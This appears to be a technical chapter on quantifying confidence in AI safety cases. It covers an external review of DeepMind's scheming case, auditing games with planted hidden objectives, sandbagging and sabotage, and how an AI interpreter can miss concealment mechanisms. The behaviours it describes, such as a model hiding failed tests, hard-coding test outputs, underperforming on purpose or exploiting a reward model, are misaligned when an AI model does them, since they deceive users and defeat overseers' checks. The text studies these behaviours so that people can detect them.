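Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about one day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts. The team then modelled the deployed system, worked out how it could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. Two reviewers went through the argument step by step, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

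Their final list has 20 defeaters, of which DeepMind had already noted 10. The table gives examples of both:

| Part of the argument | Noted by DeepMind | Added by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | – | The claim covers all severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming |
| Abilities needed | Superhuman speed or coding skill could replace stealth | The deployment could supply information or access that the model lacks |
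| Human oversight | Developers may oversee AI less closely than staff | DeepMind assumes that oversight works and gives no operational evidence |
| Stealth tests | The tests may be too hard or too specific | The tests mainly examine the model without its tools and other software |
| Awareness tests | The model may have deliberately underperformed | Most tests check the same narrow skill |

DeepMind's list focused on whether the tests were valid and whether AI differed from human staff. The reviewers more often questioned the scope of the claim and the system around the model. They found that 9 of the 11 awareness tests required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file, so they counted the 11 as about three distinct tests.

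The reviewers also looked for counterexamples to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither incident involved stealth. The CrowdStrike crash is the stronger example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

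Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the behaviours tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in deployment. Their review does not show that the model could have caused severe harm. They held the case to the standard for a release decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one.

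The structured review also failed to develop several significant doubts, which the team found when they returned to the notes from their first reading. One was that the case treated scheming ability as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part. Reviewers should therefore record their first impressions and check them again at the end.

Outsiders could raise similar doubts about the coding model. If the interpreter recorded activations in a bare test environment, the released product's memory and standing instructions might trigger a mechanism that was never active in those recordings. The 400 failed runs might also be variations on a handful of failures, which would make them much weaker evidence than 400 distinct failures.

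### When to stop searching

One common-sense rule is to stop when new reviewers find nothing new. How much this justifies depends on how hard the remaining defeaters are to see. If each reviewer has a probability *q* of noticing a particular defeater, and they work independently, the chance that *k* reviewers all miss it is

(1 − *q*)ᵏ

If each reviewer independently has probability *q* of finding a defeater, the chance that three reviewers all miss it is about 3% for an obvious defeater (*q* = 0.7) and 51% for a subtle one (*q* = 0.2). Nobody knows *q* for a defeater that nobody has found, and reviewers who share training or read the same list first are not independent. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers assess a case individually before they discuss it.

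Another approach uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many defeaters remain unseen. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by tagging some, releasing them, and counting how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. If one reviewer lists *n*₁ defeaters, another lists *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If two reviewers list 20 and 15 defeaters, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25 different defeaters, so about five should remain undiscovered.

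Bloomfield tried this with the lists from ChatGPT and Gemini. He estimated a total of about 70 defeaters from the about 40 listed. He called the result "not meaningful", partly because the two models were not independent. The estimate also depends on when two differently worded defeaters count as the same one.

The estimate can be far too low even when the reviewers are independent, because some defeaters are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 40 defeaters, 20 easy to find and 20 hard. Each reviewer finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 18 in total. On average 13 appear on both lists, so the estimate is 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. Together the reviewers have found 23, so they would conclude that two remain when 17 do, nearly all of them hard. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the search is complete, though a high one is still a good reason to continue.

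Neither rule can justify the sideclaim that the list contains every credible defeater. They can support a narrower claim, for example that three reviewers, one of them from outside the company, searched separately using named methods, found 9 of 10 planted faults, and added nothing new in the last round. The developer still has to argue that this is enough for the decision being made, and say what would prompt a new search. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a process for investigating defeaters that emerge after deployment. For the coding model, the developer should search again after any change to the model or its tools, and whenever someone discovers a new way interpretability can fail.

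## From tests of the interpreter to confidence in one step

The developer's claim depends most on the sideclaim that the AI interpreter's search would have found a concealment path if one existed. A planted-mechanism test checks this sideclaim. The interpreter searches copies of the coding model, some with a known concealment mechanism and some clean, without being told which are which. Reviewers can use its hits, misses and false alarms to judge how much a report of "nothing found" should change their confidence.

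### Evidence that would have appeared anyway

Let *C* be the claim that the model has no concealment mechanism, and *E* the interpreter's report that it found none. After reading the report, the reviewer's confidence is P(*C* | *E*). Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a high value may owe little to the evidence, because the reviewer may have been almost as confident beforehand. They therefore use confirmation measures, which describe how strongly evidence supports a claim. Two of these, named after John Maynard Keynes and Ellery Eells, compare confidence before and after:

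Keynes: log [P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*)]

Eells: P(*C* | *E*) − P(*C*)

Good's measure, which comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the one in the Assurance 2.0 rule for useful claims:

Good: log [P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | ¬*C*)]

The fraction inside the brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the evidence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the evidence has no weight. An interpreter that reported "nothing found" for every model would be right about every honest one, but its reports would give no reason to believe that any particular model was honest.

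Good's measure can also be written in terms of odds, where the odds of a claim are its probability divided by one minus its probability. It then equals the logarithm of the odds after the evidence divided by the odds before, so

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The ratio is the most convenient measure for a test record because the developer can estimate it from the interpreter's tests and publish it, and each reviewer can apply it to their own prior, or starting confidence. The values of Keynes's and Eells's measures depend on the prior as well as on the interpreter.

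Bloomfield and Rushby also show when a second piece of evidence adds to the first:

P(*C* | *E*₁ ∧ *E*₂) / P(*C* | *E*₁) = P(*E*₂ | *C* ∧ *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | *E*₁)

Suppose that, after one empty search, a second search with the same model and prompts would also come back empty 97% of the time, whether or not the coding model conceals failures. The right-hand side is then 0.97/0.97 = 1, so the second search does not change confidence. To raise confidence, the second search would need to be likely to find concealment that the first had missed.

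### A worked example

Suppose, in an invented test, that the interpreter finds 16 of 20 planted mechanisms and reports nothing for the other four. It also raises false alarms on 2 of 20 clean models, so it reports nothing for 18. The likelihood ratio of "nothing found" is

(18/20) / (4/20) = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5

A reviewer with a prior of 0.5 has odds of 1, which rise to 4.5, a confidence of 4.5/5.5 = 0.82. A reviewer with a prior of 0.9 has odds of 9, which rise to 40.5, a confidence of 0.976. The second reviewer ends up more confident mostly because they started with a higher prior.

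Twenty models are a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 is 56% to 94%, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters and includes two cases in which the target model's mechanism is harder to find than the average planted one.

| Share of mechanisms missed | Likelihood ratio | Confidence from a prior of 0.5 | Confidence from a prior of 0.9 |
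|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (best end of the interval) | 15 | 0.94 | 0.993 |
| 20% (as measured) | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.976 |
| 44% (worst end of the interval) | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 60% (natural mechanisms are harder to find) | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 80% (the mechanism is of a kind the interpreter rarely finds) | 1.1 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The last row could apply even if the overall score were accurate. The interpreter might have found all 15 mechanisms that worked through features but only one of the five that worked through attention. If concealment in the coding model works through attention, the relevant miss rate is 80%. The developer should therefore report results for each kind of mechanism separately.

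False alarms have less effect on a negative finding, as long as they are rare. The interval for 18 out of 20 runs from 68% to 99%, so the ratio varies only between 3.4 and 4.9. But the developer still has to measure the false alarm rate. If the interpreter had found the same 16 planted mechanisms but also raised alarms on 16 of the 20 clean models, the ratio would be 0.2/0.2 = 1, and a negative finding would provide no evidence despite the high detection rate.

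False alarms matter more when the interpreter reports a mechanism. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.1 = 8 in favour of concealment. For the reviewer with a prior of 0.9 against concealment, the odds of concealment rise from 1/9 to 8/9. That is a probability of 47%, so the alarm is still slightly more likely to be false than true. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same effect in medicine. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, only about 9% of those who test positive are ill.

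Engineers should investigate alarms on the clean models too. A clean copy of the coding model has no planted mechanisms, but it could still have learned during ordinary training to conceal failures, in which case an alarm would be correct.

Even if the interpreter had found all 20 planted mechanisms, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), so the test would support a ratio of only about 6.5. To support a ratio of 100, the interpreter would have to find roughly 330 planted mechanisms without a miss, and that assumes the mechanisms are independent.

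### Audits with known answers

Researchers have run several tests of this kind, although most concern hidden goals and habits, and the auditors could talk to the model as well as examine its internals. In 2025 Anthropic had four human teams investigate a model that exploited flaws in the reward model, the automated judge that scores answers during training, and concealed this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe this exercise in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and release a copy of the model for testing other auditing methods.

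Anthropic then gave the same task to an AI agent. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent succeeded in 13% of runs, partly because it fixated on early hypotheses. The success rate rose to 42% when a further program ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. The developers had used this game to improve the agent, so it may succeed less often on a model it has never seen. In the same project, a different agent that held hundreds of probing conversations found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to review the transcripts.

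AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which did not read activations. Tools that read activations improved results on some models and worsened them on others.

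One of the 14 behaviours is close to the coding model's hazard. When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that only returns the answers the tests expect, and presents it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and failed to identify the behaviour. An interpreter can therefore be shown the relevant feature and still fail to identify the mechanism.

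None of these results gives a likelihood ratio for "nothing found". The hidden-objective game had no clean models, and Sheshadri and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. Their agent also had to end each investigation with ten guesses, any one of which could count as a success, so it could not report that it had found nothing.

Two other audits did include clean models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes one by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a human team had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. Three were clean but had odd habits meant to provoke false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its own audit on three models it had trained to sabotage the company's work without hiding it, and on two models without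 that training.

| Audit | Auditor | Planted faults found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objective game | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | None in the test |
| The same game | One AI agent | In 13% of runs | None in the test |
| The same game | Many AI agents combined | In 42% of attempts | None in the test |
| AuditBench | One AI agent with the best tool | In 58.0% of runs | No rate reported |
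| Sandbagging game, first phase | Human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Saboteur audit | Human with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |

Taylor and colleagues write that their samples are too small to estimate detection rates. In a second phase, the team could also train the models but still classified only two of the five correctly. The perfect score in the saboteur audit is also weak evidence on its own, because the 95% interval for 3 out of 3 extends down to 29%.

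The saboteur audit shows that a detection rate applies to a whole procedure, including the people in it. Without the human, Anthropic's agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but its overall report left most of them out, and those transcripts barely affected average scores over thousands of transcripts. The human caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A rate measured with human help therefore does not apply to the interpreter working alone. If the safety case cites the interpreter's final report, the engineers have to score that report in the planted-mechanism test.

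The answer key can also be wrong, because a model may not show its documented behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. In the worked example, if two of the four missed mechanisms had never formed, the interpreter would have found 16 of 18, and the ratio would be about 8 instead of 4.5. Engineers have to make this check before the search, or they may be tempted to discard only the models that the interpreter missed.

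### Whether planted mechanisms resemble learned ones

A test record applies to the coding model only if the interpreter misses natural mechanisms about as often as planted ones. There are arguments that natural mechanisms are harder to find and arguments that they are easier. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of it, whereas a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues say that their models, which were trained directly to underperform, may be harder to detect than models that learn to underperform by accident, partly because their models don't need to reason in writing about underperforming.

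The best evidence comes from *The Model Organism Lottery*, in which Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviour in different ways and compared how easily interpretability tools revealed it. They used two small language models and three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They trained each behaviour into the models by seven methods, which they adjusted so that versions with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They also trained 96 "student" models, built from a different base model, to imitate the outputs of these models or of models that were only given instructions.

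The training method made a large difference to how often the behaviour was identified, although the behaviour was equally strong. An investigator using activation oracles identified it 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in their students. Models that acquired the behaviour as part of a realistic general training phase were also among the hardest to read. The difference may arise because text written to plant a behaviour has an unnatural style, which leaves traces that a student does not inherit. The tools worked best when they could compare a model with a version from before the behaviour was planted, but the developer of the coding model may have no earlier version known to be honest.

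These results suggest that a planted-mechanism test will often overstate how well the interpreter detects natural mechanisms. Detection fell by a factor of 2.5 between the trained models and their students. If the interpreter's detection rate only halved, from 80% on planted mechanisms to 40% on natural ones, its miss rate would rise from 20% to 60% and the likelihood ratio would drop from 4.5 to 1.5, as in the table for the worked example. A reviewer who thinks the two miss rates equally plausible should use their average, 40%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 and raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.69.

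Unrealistic training can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting a behaviour often damages a model's general abilities, and that the logit lens, a common tool that translates intermediate activations directly into words, then works less well. Across 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the tool's success rose with the model's general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational quality (0.61). In another collection, some models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so they gave no explanation when an auditor asked them to explain a decision. A poor detection rate on such models could reflect the damage rather than a weakness in the interpreter.

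Wang and colleagues reduce the damage by moving the trained model part of the way back towards the original. Each weight becomes

(1 − *q*) × original weight + *q* × trained weight

where *q* lies between 0 and 1, and engineers choose a value at which the behaviour remains and the model still works normally. Both studies used small models, so neither shows how much harder a natural mechanism would be to find in a frontier model. The safest response is to plant concealment by several methods and use the detection rate for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues found that this can change the picture completely. Average success across their tools was 51.3% for the most easily audited type of training and 22.2% for the hardest.

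The interpreter's tools also have to be tested on planted mechanisms under the same conditions they would face with a natural one. In Anthropic's hidden-objective model, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same documents that planted the objective, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later trained their tools only on general text, as a developer searching for an unknown mechanism would have to. Natural language autoencoders still helped agents find the objective, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. If engineers train the coding model's feature dictionary on examples of planted concealment, the resulting score will provide little evidence about concealment that nobody planted.

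### The interpreter as a fallible test oracle

Engineers can test the interpreter only with planted examples of what they recognise as concealment. If their definition is wrong, the test results may look good even though both the model and the interpreter fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, model this problem for software testing with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain facts affect the probabilities of others.

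In their example, engineers write a specification and derive two things from it: the software, and the oracle that judges whether each test came out right. A bad specification therefore tends to spoil both. The model assumes the following:

- The specification is correct with a probability of 99%.
- The software is correct with a probability of 99% if the specification is correct, and 50% if it is not.
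- Reviewers rate the specification as easy to test in 95% of cases if it is correct, and in 20% if it is not.
- If the specification is correct, the oracle is correct with a probability of 99% when the rating is high and 70% when it is low. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is almost always wrong too.
- With a correct oracle, correct software always passes and incorrect software passes 5% of the time. With a bad oracle, correct software passes half the time, and incorrect software passes more often than it would with a correct one.

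Under these assumptions, correct software passes 98.53% of the time and incorrect software 33.07% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 3. If the engineers test only when the specification has a high rating, the figures become 99.45% and 13.33%, and the ratio rises to about 7.5. Checking the specification first therefore makes a passed test more than twice as strong as evidence that the software is correct, although the tests are the same.

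This raises confidence in software that has passed only slightly, from 99.49% to 99.85%. Confidence was already 98.5% before any testing, so a high final probability is a poor guide to the quality of the evidence.

The figures of 33.07% and 13.33% do not quite follow from the printed assumptions. The report gives a 30% chance that incorrect software passes with a bad oracle, which would produce 13.7% and 7.6%. The published results require a chance of about 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby describe their inputs as "plucked from the air" and care more about the relationships between them. The check on the specification helps whether the chance is 30% or 86%.

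A high rating for the specification helps because the oracle tends to fail when the software is incorrect, which is when it is needed most. In this model the oracle is correct 97% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time when the software is incorrect, since incorrect software often comes from a bad specification. When the specification has a high rating, the oracle is correct 90% of the time on incorrect software.

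In the coding model's case, the AI interpreter serves as the oracle, the definition of concealment as the specification, and a report of "nothing found" as a passed test. If the definition leaves out the weakening of tests, the developer would not have trained the model to avoid it, the interpreter would not have searched for it, and the engineers would not have planted examples of it. The interpreter could then find all 20 planted mechanisms and still have no chance of finding one that weakens tests.

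A review of the definition before the search begins serves the same purpose as the check on the specification. Reviewers would ask whether the definition covers every way a user could fail to learn of a failure, and whether someone could tell from the model's internals if a given path meets it. The developer could also have outsiders plant some of the mechanisms without seeing the definition. If the mechanisms the interpreter misses are mostly the outsiders', the definition is probably too narrow.

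### Counting each doubt once

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in a useful claim by multiplying two factors:

confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in the sideclaim

In the worked example, the first factor is 0.82 for a reviewer with a prior of 0.5. It is tempting to put every known doubt into the second factor. The reviewer might recall that the chance of five correct labels was 90.4%, estimate a 90% chance that the replacement model is faithful enough, and calculate

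0.82 × 0.904 × 0.90 = 0.67

This counts the same doubts twice. In the planted-mechanism test, the interpreter used feature labels and a replacement model to search each copy. If a wrong label or an unfaithful replacement hid a planted mechanism, that counted as one of the four misses, which have already reduced the ratio to 4.5. The same applies to failed experiments and searches that stopped early. If the reviewer has also raised the miss rate to 60% because natural mechanisms may be harder to find, that doubt needs no further deduction either.

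The second factor should include only doubts that the test could not have exposed, such as whether the log belongs to the released version of the model. Even then, multiplying the factors slightly understates confidence. If there is a 5% chance that the log belongs to another version, the product is 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.78, which assumes that the claim is false if the log is the wrong one. But a wrong log would only make the evidence worthless and return the reviewer to the prior of 0.5, so the more accurate figure is 0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.80.

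Separate measurements of labels and replacement models are still useful when the test differs from the real search. For example, if wrong labels caused two of the four misses, and labels for the released model are wrong twice as often as those in the test, the expected miss rate rises from 20% to 30%. The ratio then falls to 3, and confidence from a prior of 0.5 falls from 0.82 to 0.75. The reviewer has lowered confidence only for the difference between the two sets of labels, which the test could not have measured.

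## Combining doubts into confidence in the whole argument

A planted-mechanism test of the complete search covers the labels, the replacement model and the investigation together. Some developers will have no such test, and others will want to know which of the three parts is weakest. In both cases, reviewers give each part its own confidence, and these must then be combined into a confidence for the whole argument.

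Suppose that reviewers of the coding model's case have a confidence of 0.90 that the labels are good enough for the search, 0.85 that the replacement model is faithful enough on runs with failed tests, and 0.80 that the interpreter investigated properly. These are example values from Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report on quantifying confidence. Depending on which of their formulas is used, the overall confidence ranges from 0.55 to 0.997. Doubt, which in this section means one minus confidence, ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150. The choice of formula can therefore matter more than any of the estimates, and the right choice depends on how the parts support the claim.

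### Steps that must all hold

The developer's argument fails unless the labels are good enough (*L*), the replacement model is good enough (*R*) and the search is good enough (*S*). Reviewers need the probability that all three claims are true.

The most cautious estimate is the sum of doubts. The chance that at least one of the claims is false cannot exceed the three doubts added together:

P(¬*L* or ¬*R* or ¬*S*) ≤ 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.45

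Confidence is therefore at least 0.55. If two parts fail together, the sum counts that outcome twice, so the true doubt is at most the sum. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists independence among the assumptions behind this limit, but the derivation does not require it.

If the three claims are independent, reviewers can multiply:

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.612

Independence is unlikely here, because a misleading label or graph would also mislead the search. The conditional chain allows for this:

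P(*L* and *R* and *S*) = P(*L*) × P(*R* | *L*) × P(*S* | *L* and *R*) = 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761

The chain is exact, but it requires reviewers to estimate conditional values. The 0.95 means that they would be 95% confident in the search if they knew that the labels and the replacement model were good enough. Their overall confidence in the search is only 0.80, so they must expect it to go badly when one of the other two parts is faulty. The numbers imply how badly:

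(0.80 − 0.761) / (1 − 0.90 × 0.89) = 0.196

If the labels or the replacement model were unsound, the search would be sound only about 20% of the time. Reviewers who find that figure implausible should revise their estimates.

The probability that all three claims are true cannot exceed that of the least likely claim, which is 0.80. Confidence in all three therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.80.

Bloomfield and Rushby call confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and advise developers to aim for about the same high level in every claim. In this example, perfect labels would raise the product from 0.612 to 0.68, and a perfect replacement model would raise it to 0.72. Removing all doubt about the search would raise it the most, to 0.765, so the developer should start with the search.

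### Why the product is no longer the default

In their earlier report, Bloomfield and Rushby proposed the product of confidences and the sum of doubts for every kind of argument step. They no longer recommend either for general use, mainly because both give very low confidence for arguments of realistic size. A step with three subclaims and a sideclaim, each at 0.99, yields a product of 0.96. If four such results feed another step, confidence falls to 0.85, then to about 0.5 at the next level and below 0.1 at the one after. At that last level, the sum of doubts gives zero confidence.

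*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes the same problem in a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment needed only seven estimates, but each had to be about 0.993 for their product to reach 0.95.

Both calculations also ignore how the argument is structured. The product for the top claim is the product of the values for all the evidence and assumptions, however the writer has connected them. A second line of evidence therefore lowers the result unless it is certain, even though good extra evidence should raise it. Bloomfield and Rushby originally let assessors correct for this by hand, for example when two small, well-justified steps deserve more confidence than one large leap despite requiring more evidence. In the 2025 report they instead choose the formula according to how the subclaims are related.

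Sometimes that relation makes multiplying the confidences exactly right. In the cyberattack fragment, the developer claims it can take a dangerous AI system out of service within a week. This requires detecting a new kind of attack within one day, updating the safety case within five days, and taking the system offline within one more. With confidences of 48%, 81% and 56%, the product is about 22%, which is low because the evidence is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the later claims already assume that the earlier stages succeeded, so these numbers are conditional and their product is the confidence that all three stages succeed.

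The developer of the coding model therefore can't claim higher confidence just by dropping the product as a general rule. The argument still needs good labels, a faithful replacement model and a sound search.

### Lines of support that can stand in for each other

The newer method starts from a picture. Imagine every way in which a claim could be false as an area, with larger regions for the more probable ways. Each subclaim eliminates part of the area, and confidence in the claim is the part that the subclaims eliminate together. For two subclaims *A* and *B*,

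confidence = conf(*A*) + conf(*B*) − overlap

where the overlap is the part that both eliminate, which the sum would otherwise count twice.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives a confidence of 0.95 and static analysis gives 0.90. If the two methods are independent, static analysis removes 90% of the doubt that testing left. The remaining doubt is the product of the two doubts, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 0.995. If static analysis eliminates only concerns that testing has already eliminated, confidence stays at 0.95. Bloomfield and Rushby call this containment and see little use for it except as a cautious limit when nobody can justify independence.

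The independence assumption matters most when each line of argument is weak. Two lines that each have a confidence of 0.49 give a combined confidence of 0.74 if they are independent, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.49, if they overlap completely, to 0.98, if they don't overlap at all.

Subclaims can also divide the area between them. Suppose that 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and that the engineers' confidence for these parts is 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80. The weighted partition gives

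0.60 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.905

A weighted average suits a claim about a single case that could fall into any one of the parts. For example, the coding model's next run could be short or long, so confidence that it will report a failure honestly in that run can be averaged over the two. A weighted average does not suit the claim that the model has no path to a deleted test, a false pass or an omitted failure, because a single path would make that claim false. If reviewers' confidence that each path is absent were 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 respectively, their confidence that all three are absent could be at most 0.80, even though a weighted average could be higher.

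The table applies each formula to the original three values. In the formulas, *c* stands for confidence, *d* for doubt and *w* for a weight.

| Method | Formula | When it is right | Result | Suitable for the interpreter's three steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃) | All steps necessary, any dependence | 0.55 | Yes, as a lower limit |
| Product | *c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃ | All necessary and independent | 0.612 | Only if they are independent |
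| Conditional chain | *c*₁ × P(2 \| 1) × P(3 \| 1 and 2) | All necessary, with known dependence | 0.761 | Yes |
| Smallest value | min(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃) | All necessary, with the greatest possible overlap | 0.80 | Yes, as an upper limit |
| Plain average | (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) / 3 | Each subclaim covers an equal, separate share of cases | 0.85 | No |
| Weighted partition | *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Each subclaim covers its own share of cases | 0.865 | No |
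| Containment | max(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃) | Each line is enough alone, and they overlap completely | 0.90 | No |
| Product of doubts | 1 − *d*₁ × *d*₂ × *d*₃ | Each line is enough alone, and they are independent | 0.997 | No |

The developer could report 0.997 only by treating the labels, the replacement model and the search as three separate demonstrations that the model is honest. But accurate labels are not evidence of honesty until someone uses them in a search.

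### Multiplying by the sideclaim

Each of these formulas combines only the subclaims. The parent claim also depends on the sideclaim, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by it:

conf(parent) = *k* × conf(subclaims combined) × conf(sideclaim)

The factor *k* is less than 1 when the inference is not fully convincing, and 1 otherwise. If confidence is 0.8 in a single subclaim and 0.9 in the sideclaim, and *k* is 0.95, confidence in the parent claim is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. The formula assumes that the truth of the sideclaim doesn't affect confidence in the subclaims. If it does, reviewers have to estimate their confidence in the subclaims assuming the sideclaim is true.

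The result can never exceed confidence in the sideclaim, which is sometimes too severe. In the example of unreachable code, the sideclaim is that testing and static analysis are sufficiently diverse and independent. Bloomfield and Rushby give it 0.90, which reduces the combined confidence from 0.995 to just under 0.90. They conclude that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful. But the result is below the 0.95 that testing provided alone, and a second method should not make the first one worse. If the sideclaim is only about independence, its failure would still leave the evidence from testing, and a better estimate is

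0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.99

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, make a more general objection. When a sideclaim is false, the parent claim is not false but uncertain, because the argument no longer provides a reason for or against it. If *A* stands for the subclaims, *B* for the sideclaim and *C* for the parent claim, and a probability of 0.5 represents complete ignorance, then

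P(*C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B*) + 0.5 × (1 − P(*B*))

The last term makes the same kind of correction as returning to the prior after finding that a search log belongs to the wrong version of the model. Hafver and colleagues warn against using their own formula, because its numbers would look more precise than the knowledge behind them. They prefer to mark the parent claim "uncertain" until someone has established the sideclaim. Still, the formula shows that simple multiplication gives a lower limit on confidence in the claim, because the product measures confidence that the argument holds, and the claim could be true even if the argument fails.

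### One fault behind several steps

Claims that look separate can depend on the same component. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software tasks that must not interfere with one another. A writer might divide this requirement into one claim that the tasks are separate in time and another that they are separate in memory. The operating system's kernel may enforce both kinds of separation, so a fault in the kernel could make both claims false.

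In the coding model's case, the shared component is the AI interpreter. The same language model may have written the labels, read the graphs and decided when to stop. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it is systematically wrong, for example because it takes any cheerful summary to be an honest one, and that its steps then give no support at all. If 0.761 is the confidence without such a fault, the total is

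0.95 × 0.761 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.723

This calculation would count the fault twice if the reviewers had already allowed for it in the 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. To prevent this, they should estimate each number assuming that the interpreter is not systematically wrong.

The drop from 0.761 to 0.723 is modest. A common cause does more damage when the developer adds evidence that is supposed to be independent. Suppose the developer ultimately wants to claim that the model does not hide failed tests from users. The search of the model's internals is one line of support. As a second line, the developer gives the model tasks in which tests fail, has someone grade its closing messages, and reaches a confidence of 0.80 from this evidence alone. Either line could support the claim without the other, so the product of doubts is now the right formula. If the lines are independent and the interpreter has no systematic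 fault, confidence is

1 − (1 − 0.761) × (1 − 0.80) = 0.952

But suppose that the AI interpreter also graded the closing messages. If it is systematically wrong, both lines give way together, and the total is

0.95 × 0.952 = 0.905

If people had graded the messages, the fault would have affected only the first line, and the total would have been 1 − (1 − 0.723) × 0.20 = 0.945. Reusing the AI as the grader therefore raises the remaining doubt from 5.5% to 9.5%.

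More behavioural evidence from the same grader soon stops helping. In the table, each added line of evidence would give a confidence of 0.80 on its own, and the lines are independent except for the shared fault.

| Behavioural lines added | Confidence with no shared fault | Confidence if the same AI graded every line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.761 | 0.723 |
| One | 0.952 | 0.905 |
| Two | 0.990 | 0.941 |
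| Three | 0.998 | 0.948 |

The last column can never pass 0.95, however many lines the developer adds, because the 5% chance of a systematic fault applies to all of them at once.

As with errors in several feature labels, a developer who wrongly assumes independence will be too pessimistic about the interpreter's steps, which must all hold. That mistake is safe, but the same assumption is dangerous for the additional evidence, because the developer will overestimate how well the lines of evidence back each other up.

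### Whether a different AI would be independent

Research on AI judges suggests that having a different language model grade the closing messages would help less than the developer might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable.

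Judges built on different companies' models may still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Of the combinations tested, frontier models mixed with open-weight ones gave the most independent information. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

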